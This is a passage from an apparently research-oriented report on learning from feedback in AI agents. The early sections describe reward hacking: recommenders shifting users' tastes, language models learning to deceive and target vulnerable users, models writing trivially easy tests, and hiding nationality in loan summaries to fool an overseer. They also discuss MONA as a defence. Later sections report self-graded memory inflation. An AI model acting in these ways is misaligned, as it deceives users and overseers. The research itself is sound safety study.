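| Long-run, with penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward the tastes that were easiest to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

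When Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for shifting tastes, the long horizon produced the best scores on both other measures. The long horizon was therefore harmful only when the reward ignored how users changed. This comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because the training objective included the same measures the researchers used to judge it. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how strong it is on real platforms.

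Language models can learn to exploit users too. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

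### MONA: one step at a time, with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking without having to detect it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise only

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this action

The overseer can be a person or a model, and the approval is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps do not affect how the agent learns to act now, so the effective horizon is one step. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

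The overseer's approval takes the place of a critic. A critic learns from later rewards, so it will come to place a high value on the first move of a successful cheat, whereas the overseer's approval must not depend on what happened after the action. This also keeps the luck in later outcomes out of the agent's training, but more experience won't correct the overseer's mistakes as it would a critic's.

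Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. It earned reward first for tests that were valid and correct, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured score was high and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA its measured score was lower and its code was better.
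- **Reviewing loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant it presented a tiny gap between income and expenses as a strength, and for an otherwise identical English applicant it presented the gap as a worry. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions, and it did about as well as possible without that information.
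- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** In a small grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the task. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then score with both.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for the grid world, extracted from the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

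In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference in their results came from the horizon. But these tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that it had room to improve. The grid world had longer runs, but its approval came from the values of a policy that already behaved as intended, and real overseers won't have such a policy.

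Farquhar and colleagues also tested noisy approval in the grid world. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The result also comes mostly from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

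Even with a good overseer, MONA gives up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for existing systems, and proposed it for when people could no longer reliably detect agents' cheating.

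### Who judges the long run

Training on a short horizon can also fail. The flattering GPT-4o update and the shopping assistants trained on immediate ratings both relied on feedback from people who had not yet experienced the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this, because a flattering answer earns its reward in one step and the agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of an action. In the programming task, a MONA agent could also write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and using other methods to improve that judgement.

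To counter flattery, Liang and colleagues showed evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave feedback. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking, and the loan task provides some evidence for this. When they replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a second, frozen model's loan decision, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because a summary's tone affected the frozen model's decision.

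Both sides want long-run consequences to count, but they disagree about whether to judge the agent by someone's prediction of those consequences or by the consequences themselves. The two experiments are easier to reconcile when we consider what the agent could influence. In the loan task, the agent wrote the text that determined the outcome used to score it. In the shopping task, the simulator had no access to the conversation, so the assistant could influence what the customer bought but not the simulator's rating of how suitable it was.

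Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who approves only steps that would fit the overseer's own plan. The second safest is an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, and they expect this option to be the right choice in many cases. Approval based on simulated outcomes is less safe, and approval based on real outcomes turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent can do more when approval depends more on outcomes, but people can understand less of why it succeeds.

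Designers also need to check an overseer's predictions, which they can do only against later outcomes. But if they correct the overseer after every outcome, approval gradually becomes an outcome reward again. It is safer to check the predictions on a held-out set of cases, as with surrogates, provided that the outcomes of those cases are kept out of training.

In the workshop, a technician whom the program can't influence counts the working pumps, so a long horizon is reasonable. Requiring an engineer's approval would mostly add the engineer's prejudices about suppliers. But if the program also chose which pumps the technician tested, with a long horizon it could learn to buy cheap batches and send only the best pumps for testing. Having an engineer approve each order and test sample in advance would then be safer, even if the engineer sometimes rejected a good but unfamiliar supplier.

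## Testing language-model agents for overreaction and correcting it

A language-model agent can overreact in its forecasts without overreacting in its choices, or the reverse, so each should be tested separately. A forecasting test measures how far the model's estimates move after a new result, and a repeated-choice test measures how readily it switches options.

### A forecasting test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B the task that Afrouzi and colleagues had set for people. The procedure works with any language model:

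1. Generate a series with a known persistence and give the model the last 40 numbers as text.
2. Ask it to forecast the next two numbers.
3. Reveal the next number, drop the oldest and ask again, for about 40 rounds.
4. Regress the forecast errors on the forecast revisions, as in the studies of people. A negative coefficient again means overreaction.

Gao and colleagues used six levels of persistence, with 1,248 observations at each. The table compares their coefficients with those of a rule that repeats the last number. The rule's coefficient at each level is −(1 − persistence) ÷ 2.

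| Persistence | Repeating the last number | Qwen, plain prompt | Qwen, told to be a rational investor | Qwen, warned about extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 |
| 1 (random walk) | 0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 |

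With the plain prompt, Qwen overreacted at every level of persistence and, like people, overreacted most at zero persistence. Its coefficient there was close to the one produced by repeating the last number. But repeating the last number is the correct forecast for a random walk, so the coefficient of −0.260 for the random walk must have another cause. The model may have extended the latest move, or its forecasts may have contained erratic errors, which also make the coefficient negative.

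The task's wording may have added to the bias. Gao and colleagues asked for predicted changes instead of levels, to imitate how people read a chart. A model that answered "no change" was therefore predicting that the last value would repeat.

They also tested real shares. Each prompt gave twelve monthly returns for a company in the S&P 500 index and asked for the next month's return. The prompts left out names and dates because these might have let the model recall what happened. In data from 2016 to 2024, a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised the forecast by 3.9 points (a loading of 0.394). The same difference a month earlier raised it by 1.1 points, and in the oldest month by about 0.3. When the latest month's return was 10 points higher, the actual return in the following month was about 0.5 points lower, though this reversal was only marginally significant.

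ChatGPT showed the same tendency in an earlier study. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on past Forcerank contests. The researchers gave it twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them by how well they would do the next week. The latest week influenced its rankings most, as it had for human users, and the shares it ranked higher tended to do worse. The pattern was similar when the researchers showed it price charts instead of numbers.

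### What prompts and model size change

Telling Qwen that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference on the artificial series and raised the loading on the latest month to 0.430. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it worked better. It lowered the loading to 0.234 and roughly halved the coefficients on the most persistent series. However, it hardly changed the result at zero persistence, where overreaction was worst.

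*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also found a small benefit from a rational-investor prompt, which increased rational answers to questions about beliefs by 3.3% across twelve models. But longer advice could backfire, as adding a summary of research on human biases cut rational answers to three questions about risky choices by about 29%.

Their forecasting results suggest that overreaction depends on the model. They used the same six levels of persistence but showed the numbers as charts, then estimated the persistence implied by the forecasts. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the estimates were close to the true values when forecasting one step ahead. Three smaller models overestimated persistence, especially when it was low. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling the large models the general form of the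 process, without its parameter values, made their one-step forecasts worse.

Small models still have this problem. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial earnings announcements and reversed one feature at a time. In five of six models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, reversing the recent price trend changed the forecast more than reversing whether earnings beat expectations. Accuracy on a separate numerical check ranged from 51% to 96%, so some of these models may have ignored the earnings because they couldn't compare the figures.

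### A repeated-choice test

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two older models, on choices between options with unknown payoffs. Their procedure was:

1. Ask the model to pick A or B, without describing the payoffs.
2. Show what its choice paid and what the other option would have paid.
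3. Repeat for 100 rounds, with 40 independent runs, varying which option comes first.
4. Compare each choice with those of simple rules, such as picking whichever option paid more in the last round or whichever has the higher average so far.

Across four tasks, the last-result rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how the history was presented. It matched 67% of people's choices. The higher-average rule matched 51% to 67% of the models' choices and 65% of people's.

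One task shows how this leads to losses. Option A always gave 0, while option B gave +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 per round. The last-result rule picks B in 90% of rounds, and the models picked it in 74% to 90%. They usually overreacted to a loss of 10 by avoiding B for one round, then went back to it and almost ignored the loss.

Even when a rule matches most of a model's choices, the model may not be following it, because different rules often pick the same option. When GPT-4o mini received the history as an ordinary chat, a rule that repeats a choice after a gain and otherwise switches matched 88% of its choices, compared with 78% for the last-result rule. The format of the history also mattered. When each prompt gave Gemini a full list of past results, it picked the option with the higher average 96% of the time in the task where one option never paid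 less than the other.

The bandit study by Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek underreacted instead. Their fitted step sizes were low, and they almost never switched options after an unrewarded choice. When both options paid out 25% of the time and sampling was at its least random setting, they switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices.

The low step sizes don't fully explain this. In the fitted rule, estimates start at zero, rewards are never negative, and only the chosen option's estimate changes. After an option gives a positive reward, its estimate therefore stays above zero, the estimate for an untried option, no matter how many failures follow. An agent that always picked the option with the higher estimate would never try the other one, even with a large step size.

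Good overall scores can hide a model's rigidity. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), five models beat people at a gambling task, but in a card-sorting task most of the models' errors came from sticking to an old rule.

### How both faults can arise

Horowitz and Plonsky gave the models the results of both options, so their prompts always showed when the unchosen option had done better. Wang and colleagues gave only the chosen option's result. A model that follows the most encouraging recent evidence in its prompt could therefore switch often in the first test and get stuck on one option in the second. But the studies also used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

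Wording can have a large effect too. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with average rewards of either 75, 50 and 25 or −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the options are the same in both versions, but the models explored much more when the rewards were negative. The rewards in Wang and colleagues' task were gold coins or nothing, and the lack of negative rewards may have contributed to the models' reluctance to switch.

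The names of the options affected performance even when results contained no noise. With meaningless labels, Qwen3-32B lost 16% of the reward it could have lost, about the same as a standard bandit algorithm. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", it lost 79%. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss only from 15% to 27%.

Another possible cause is that Horowitz and Plonsky, like Wang and colleagues, made the models answer with a single character, leaving no room for written reasoning. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between gambles, sometimes after showing them 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always picked the option with the higher expected payoff, and seeing a list of past payoffs instead of the odds usually made little difference. Conversational models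 did much worse, especially with lists. This suggests room to reason might reduce overreaction to the last result, but each model made a single choice from a finished history and did not have to adapt as results came in.

### Training can make an agent greedy

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit tasks of 50 rounds, then tested them for up to 300 rounds. They compared training on the rewards with training to imitate UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried.

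The table shows results for the larger model with five options. "Abandoned the best option" means that the agent never picked it again after round 50.

| Agent | Average reward over 300 rounds | Picked the option with the highest average so far | Abandoned the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 92% | 1.6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 7.8% |
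| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95% | 3.1% |
| Always picks the highest average | 1.01 | 98% | 25% |

Training raised the average reward but made the agents greedier, and some gave up on the best option after early bad luck. The 7.8% rate of giving up represents only five of 64 runs, so the differences between the trained agents are uncertain. Another version's training rewards were based on each option's true average, which removed the noise. It still abandoned the best option in 3.1% of runs, so noisy training rewards are probably not the only cause of this behavior.

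The agent that learned to match UCB shows how this can happen. UCB's bonus for an option tried n times by round t is 0.5 × √(ln t ÷ n). In its written reasoning, the agent usually replaced t with n + 1. For an option tried twice, the correct bonus grows from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, and would eventually become large enough to make the agent try that option again. With the same multiplier of 0.5, the agent's bonus stays at 0.37 however many rounds pass. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that UCB mostly picks the option with the highest average late in a game, so the agent could earn most of its training reward by doing the same.

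These options had fixed averages. If the best option could change, an agent that never retested the others would lose more.

### When the reliable tool changes

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested newer models on that problem. Each agent had three groups of equivalent tools for a scheduling task, and the group that worked changed without warning. In control runs, the same group worked throughout.

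The table gives completion rates for the control and for a change to a group that had never worked before. The routing score is the product of the shares of tool calls sent to the working group after each scheduled change. For example, an agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group | Routing score, standard prompt | Routing score, added instruction |
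| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed most turns despite its low routing score because it usually called several groups at once. This protected it from changes but wasted calls. DeepSeek tended to pick one group early and keep using it after that group stopped working.

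The added instruction told agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. It helped the two strongest models a great deal. But it is close to a rule of acting only on the last result, which corrected rigidity here because each change lasted at least 25 turns. The same instruction can cause overreaction in other environments. If a good tool failed at random 10% of the time, an agent following the instruction would switch away from it once every ten uses on average.

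### Fine-tuning on rational forecasts

Because prompts barely improved Qwen's forecasts, Gao and colleagues changed the model's parameters. They generated 128 new series at each level of persistence, which gave about 30,000 training examples. Each example paired a history with the correct forecast, calculated from the formula. The actual next number would have added noise to the training targets.

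They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction:

new weights = W + B × A

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, and B and A are much smaller matrices. For example, a W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Gao and colleagues stopped training when forecasts on a separate validation set no longer improved. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

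On new test series, the fine-tuned model's coefficients ranged from −0.073 to −0.003, and none was distinguishable from zero. Some overreaction may remain, since the 95% interval at zero persistence runs from about −0.17 to +0.02.

For shares, no formula gives the correct forecast, so the researchers used the investment returns that followed as training targets. They trained on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop, and tested on 2016 to 2024, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising the test data. The loading on the latest month went from +0.394 to −0.120, so the model now predicted that recent winners would do worse.

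### Judgement or a new habit?

A model could pass the overreaction test by learning to predict reversals everywhere. The artificial series provide some evidence against this. If a model judges persistence correctly, its forecasts should vary little when persistence is low and a lot when it is high. The table compares the standard deviation of the correct one-step forecasts with that of Qwen's forecasts.

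| Persistence | Correct forecasts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

The fine-tuned model adjusted its forecasts to each series, which it could not have done by simply predicting reversals in every series. But the test series had the same mean, amount of noise and six levels of persistence as the training series, so the model may have learned to recognise six patterns.

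Its two-step forecasts were also much less accurate. At zero persistence every correct forecast is 0, but the two-step forecasts averaged 6 and had a standard deviation of 12. The regression can miss this because the errors of an accurate one-step forecast are unrelated to the revision, however bad the earlier two-step forecast was.

The share results look more like a habit. In the test period, the actual loading of next month's investment return on the latest month's was −0.048, with a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0. The fine-tuned model predicted reversals about two and a half times as strong, with a loading of −0.120, which is outside that interval. This is possibly because its training data included spring 2009, when the worst past performers rebounded sharply.

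The fine-tuned model's forecasts contained useful information. When a forecast was one percentage point higher, the actual investment return was 0.14 points higher on average, compared with 0.07 points lower before fine-tuning. With correctly scaled forecasts, the return would be a full point higher. But the average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%. Fine-tuning therefore removed extrapolation but added other errors, which a test of extrapolation alone would not detect.

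### A test battery for noise and drift

Testing a model in only one environment can lead to the wrong correction. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 models a forecasting task with separate temporary and permanent shocks, which correspond to noise and drift. All of them overreacted in the stable environment and underreacted in the unstable one. GPT-4's step size was 0.16 in the stable environment, where the best value was 0, and 0.33 in the unstable one, where the best value was 0.94. A developer who tested only the stable environment might reduce the model's step size and make its underreaction in the unstable one worse.

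A better battery would vary noise and drift independently. The Kalman formula gives the best step size for each combination when values follow a random walk:

| Noise variance | Drift variance | Best step size | Forecast change when the last result is 10 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.62 | 6.2 |

An agent that always used a step size of 0.32 would be about right on average, but it would overreact in the two conditions with little drift and underreact in the other two.

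The forecasting half of the battery could work like this:

1. Generate many histories of at least 40 results in each condition.
2. Copy each history and raise only the last result by 10.
3. Ask for a forecast from each version in a fresh conversation, and average the differences.
4. Repeat with an older result changed. If raising it lowers the forecast, the model is probably extrapolating a trend.
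5. Run everything once with the noise and drift stated in the prompt and once without.

Comparing paired histories averages out random slips in the forecasts, which look like overreaction in the error-on-revision regression. The last step helps show whether the model fails to infer the noise and drift or fails to use them. When the noise and drift are not stated, the fair benchmark is a statistical program that estimates them from the same 40 results.

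For the choice half, the agent would pick between two options whose averages drift under the same four conditions. Some runs would show both results and others only the chosen one. Developers should also vary the names, the order, the sign of the rewards and whether the model can reason before answering. Three measurements would separate the main faults:

- how often the agent switches after one bad result when the better option hasn't changed;
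- how many rounds it takes to switch after a lasting reversal;
- how often it abandons the better option for the rest of the run.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether outdated context causes failures. One way is to repeat a failed choice with a prompt that includes only the results since the reversal. If the agent now chooses correctly, the older results contributed to the failure.

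A fine-tuned model should also be tested on conditions missing from its training, such as new levels of persistence, a different mean or a steady climb. If the model has learned to judge the evidence, its forecasts should follow the climb, but if it has only learned to predict reversals, it will keep forecasting a fall. The model should then repeat the choice tests, since better forecasts won't help an agent that never tries the other option.

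Each condition needs many runs. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, on a task in which the better option reversed. Centaur adapted weakly on average, and in some of the 32 runs it did not adapt at all. Rare failures need even larger samples. If an agent abandons the best option in 5 of 64 runs, the result is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 17%. The same observed rate over 400 runs would narrow that range to roughly 6% to 11%.

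## Agents that write lessons from their own lucky and unlucky results

Many language-model agents now keep learning after training, without changing their parameters, by writing notes about past runs and reading them before later ones. A note written after a lucky or unlucky result can affect the agent's choices long after that result would have faded from a running average.

### How written memory works

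*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the agent writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead, then reads it before trying again. Over 12 rounds, it completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld household tasks.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, extended the idea to a stream of different tasks:

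1. The agent finds the most similar past tasks and adds their notes to its instructions.
2. It attempts the new task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
4. The model writes up to three notes, following one instruction after a success and another after a failure.
5. The agent adds the notes to its memory, with no step for removing old ones.

Using notes written from past attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena from 40.5% to 48.8%. Notes from failures can be useful too. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures.

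The risk comes from how notes store evidence. Each new result reduces the weight of an earlier failure in a running average, but a note that recommends avoiding a tool stays the same however many results follow, and it usually doesn't record how many failures it was based on. An agent that follows the note also stops using the tool, so it gets no new results that could correct the note.

### Outcome bias

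People make a similar mistake, called *outcome bias*, when they let the result of a decision affect how good they think it was, even when they already know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve pain and add five years to life expectancy but had an 8% risk of death. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

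Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people, showing each person only one outcome. Those who saw a success rated the decision about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who saw a failure. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count.

In a series of similar decisions, each result can improve the estimated probabilities for the next one, and Baron and Hershey don't argue otherwise. But when the record is already long, one more result should barely change the estimate. Suppose one tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and another in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the first tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%. If the tools' true reliability never changes, the first tool would have to fail 95 times in a row to rank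 below the second.

### Separating the lesson from the result

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents' notes contain this bias and pass it on to later decisions. The study used 256 artificial worlds, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools that cost the same. The log showed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, with success rates of 80% to 93% for the better one and 50% to 70% for the worse one.

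In each world, a scripted agent had used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, using ReasoningBank's published instructions with two small wording changes. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki published the design and planned analysis before collecting any of the 90,084 answers from eleven models.

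The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a run with the better one.

| Note in memory | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Order to use the worse tool, with no reason | 17.6% | 15.0% |

A failure might put a model off a tool without any lesson, so the main measure subtracts that reaction:

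effect of the lesson = (worse-tool rate after failure − rate after success, each with its own lesson) − (the same difference with an irrelevant fact)

This gives (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson added no observations about the tools beyond those the new session could find in the log or the previous result, so a session that knew this should not have changed its choice.

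The lesson affected the models' choices only when the previous run was reported as a failure. When that run had succeeded, models that read the same lesson almost never chose the worse tool. For agents that can see a good log, this is evidence against the most extreme worry, that one unlucky run makes an agent avoid a tool permanently. But the better tool will eventually fail again, and the study didn't test whether an old lesson would then influence the choice again.

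Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent. The effect was 4.2 points in worlds with the statement and 18.1 points in the others. Choosing the worse tool was a clear error only in worlds with the statement. In the others, it could be reasonable to suspect a lasting fault, although the log also included a description of both tools as working that day. The two figures come from different worlds, so they don't prove that the statement itself reduced the effect.

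### Which models followed the lesson

Six models showed a clear effect, from 11 points for Grok 4.7 to 35 for Qwen 3.8 Max. The other four were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The study ruled out an effect of 10 points or more for the remaining five models. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never chose the worse tool in the conditions used to measure the effect. The other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, probably had small effects of about 5 and 3 points. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they wrote the lessons or how they used them.

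The printed examples suggest one way the error happens. In one lesson, Qwen recommended trying the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to its first choice of tool in a new run, even though failures were independent according to the log. Two other examples, from Grok and Mistral, followed the same pattern, but Nakayashiki didn't measure how common it was. Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote a lesson that recorded both tools' success rates and described a single failure as "expected variance".

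Searching for lessons that name the worse tool would have missed the problem. None of Grok's failure lessons named it, yet Grok showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its failure lessons and never chose it. Testing whether a model obeys planted orders would also have missed some cases. Grok and Kimi K3 almost never obeyed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, but their own lessons misled them both.

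### Why lucky successes had little effect

After a lucky success with the worse tool, models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. The measured effect was 0.2 percentage points, and the study ruled out an effect of 10 points or more for each model. DeepSeek came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it.

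Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference. ReasoningBank's instruction after a failure is to reflect on why the run failed and to prefer practical recovery procedures, which implies that something needs fixing even when the agent chose well and was unlucky. The instruction after a success doesn't call for a change, and the log still shows that the other tool is better. The scripts also differed, in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one. The study didn't test these explanations separately.

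### Two changes to the writing instructions

Nakayashiki tested two remedies. The first added a note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

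| Model | Original instructions | Decision-quality note | Neutral instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
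| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

By the study's standard, the decision-quality note helped three of the six affected models and the neutral instruction helped five. Neither clearly helped Mistral. The neutral instruction introduced both the shared wording and the "no change" option, so the results don't show which helped more.

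The biggest limitation of Nakayashiki's study is that no tool's reliability ever changed. The study therefore measures how well the remedies prevent overreaction, but not how much underreaction they cause. An instruction that made every lesson recommend no change would have scored almost perfectly, but in practice it could stop an agent from noticing a broken tool. In the earlier search-tool example, an agent that ignored the fault instead of switching to the backup would succeed 20 percentage points less often. A fairer test would also include worlds where the failure marks a lasting fault, and would score the remedies on both kinds of world.

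The study also tested only one lesson, read once by a model that had the full log. An agent without the log might rely on the lesson more. The study also didn't include a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

### When agents grade their own work

Nakayashiki told each writer the result of the run, but working agents often have to judge their own results. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found that three models marked 31% to 54% of their own wrong answers to factual questions as correct. The agent then stores these wrong answers as successes and uses them as examples.

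Asadolahi and colleagues model how the errors build up. The share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is

e·m ÷ (e·m + (1 − e)·s)

Here e is the agent's error rate, m is the share of wrong answers it marks correct, and s is the share of right answers it marks correct. On a benchmark of database queries, m was 0.76 and s was 0.90. With an error rate of 0.32, 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. But bad memories cause more errors, which create more bad memories. When the model includes this feedback, the share of trusted memories that are wrong settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%.

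Using a stronger model as the judge helped little, because its mistakes overlapped with the agent's. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes agreed on a grade, they were right only 21% of the time. Regrading with the largest GPT-5.4 model raised the correlation between stored scores and actual correctness from 0.22 to 0.32, while checking answers against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81.

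For database queries, the researchers used checks that didn't require the right answer, such as whether a query crashed or returned no result when the question implied there would be one. About 90% of the memories these checks flagged were wrong. Lowering the flagged memories' scores raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no memory. These are averages over only two task orders, in which accuracy rose by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

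Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank performed about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. However, they simulated the less accurate judges by flipping correct labels at random, so the test didn't cover judges that consistently approve the same kind of mistake.

### When task order changes the lessons

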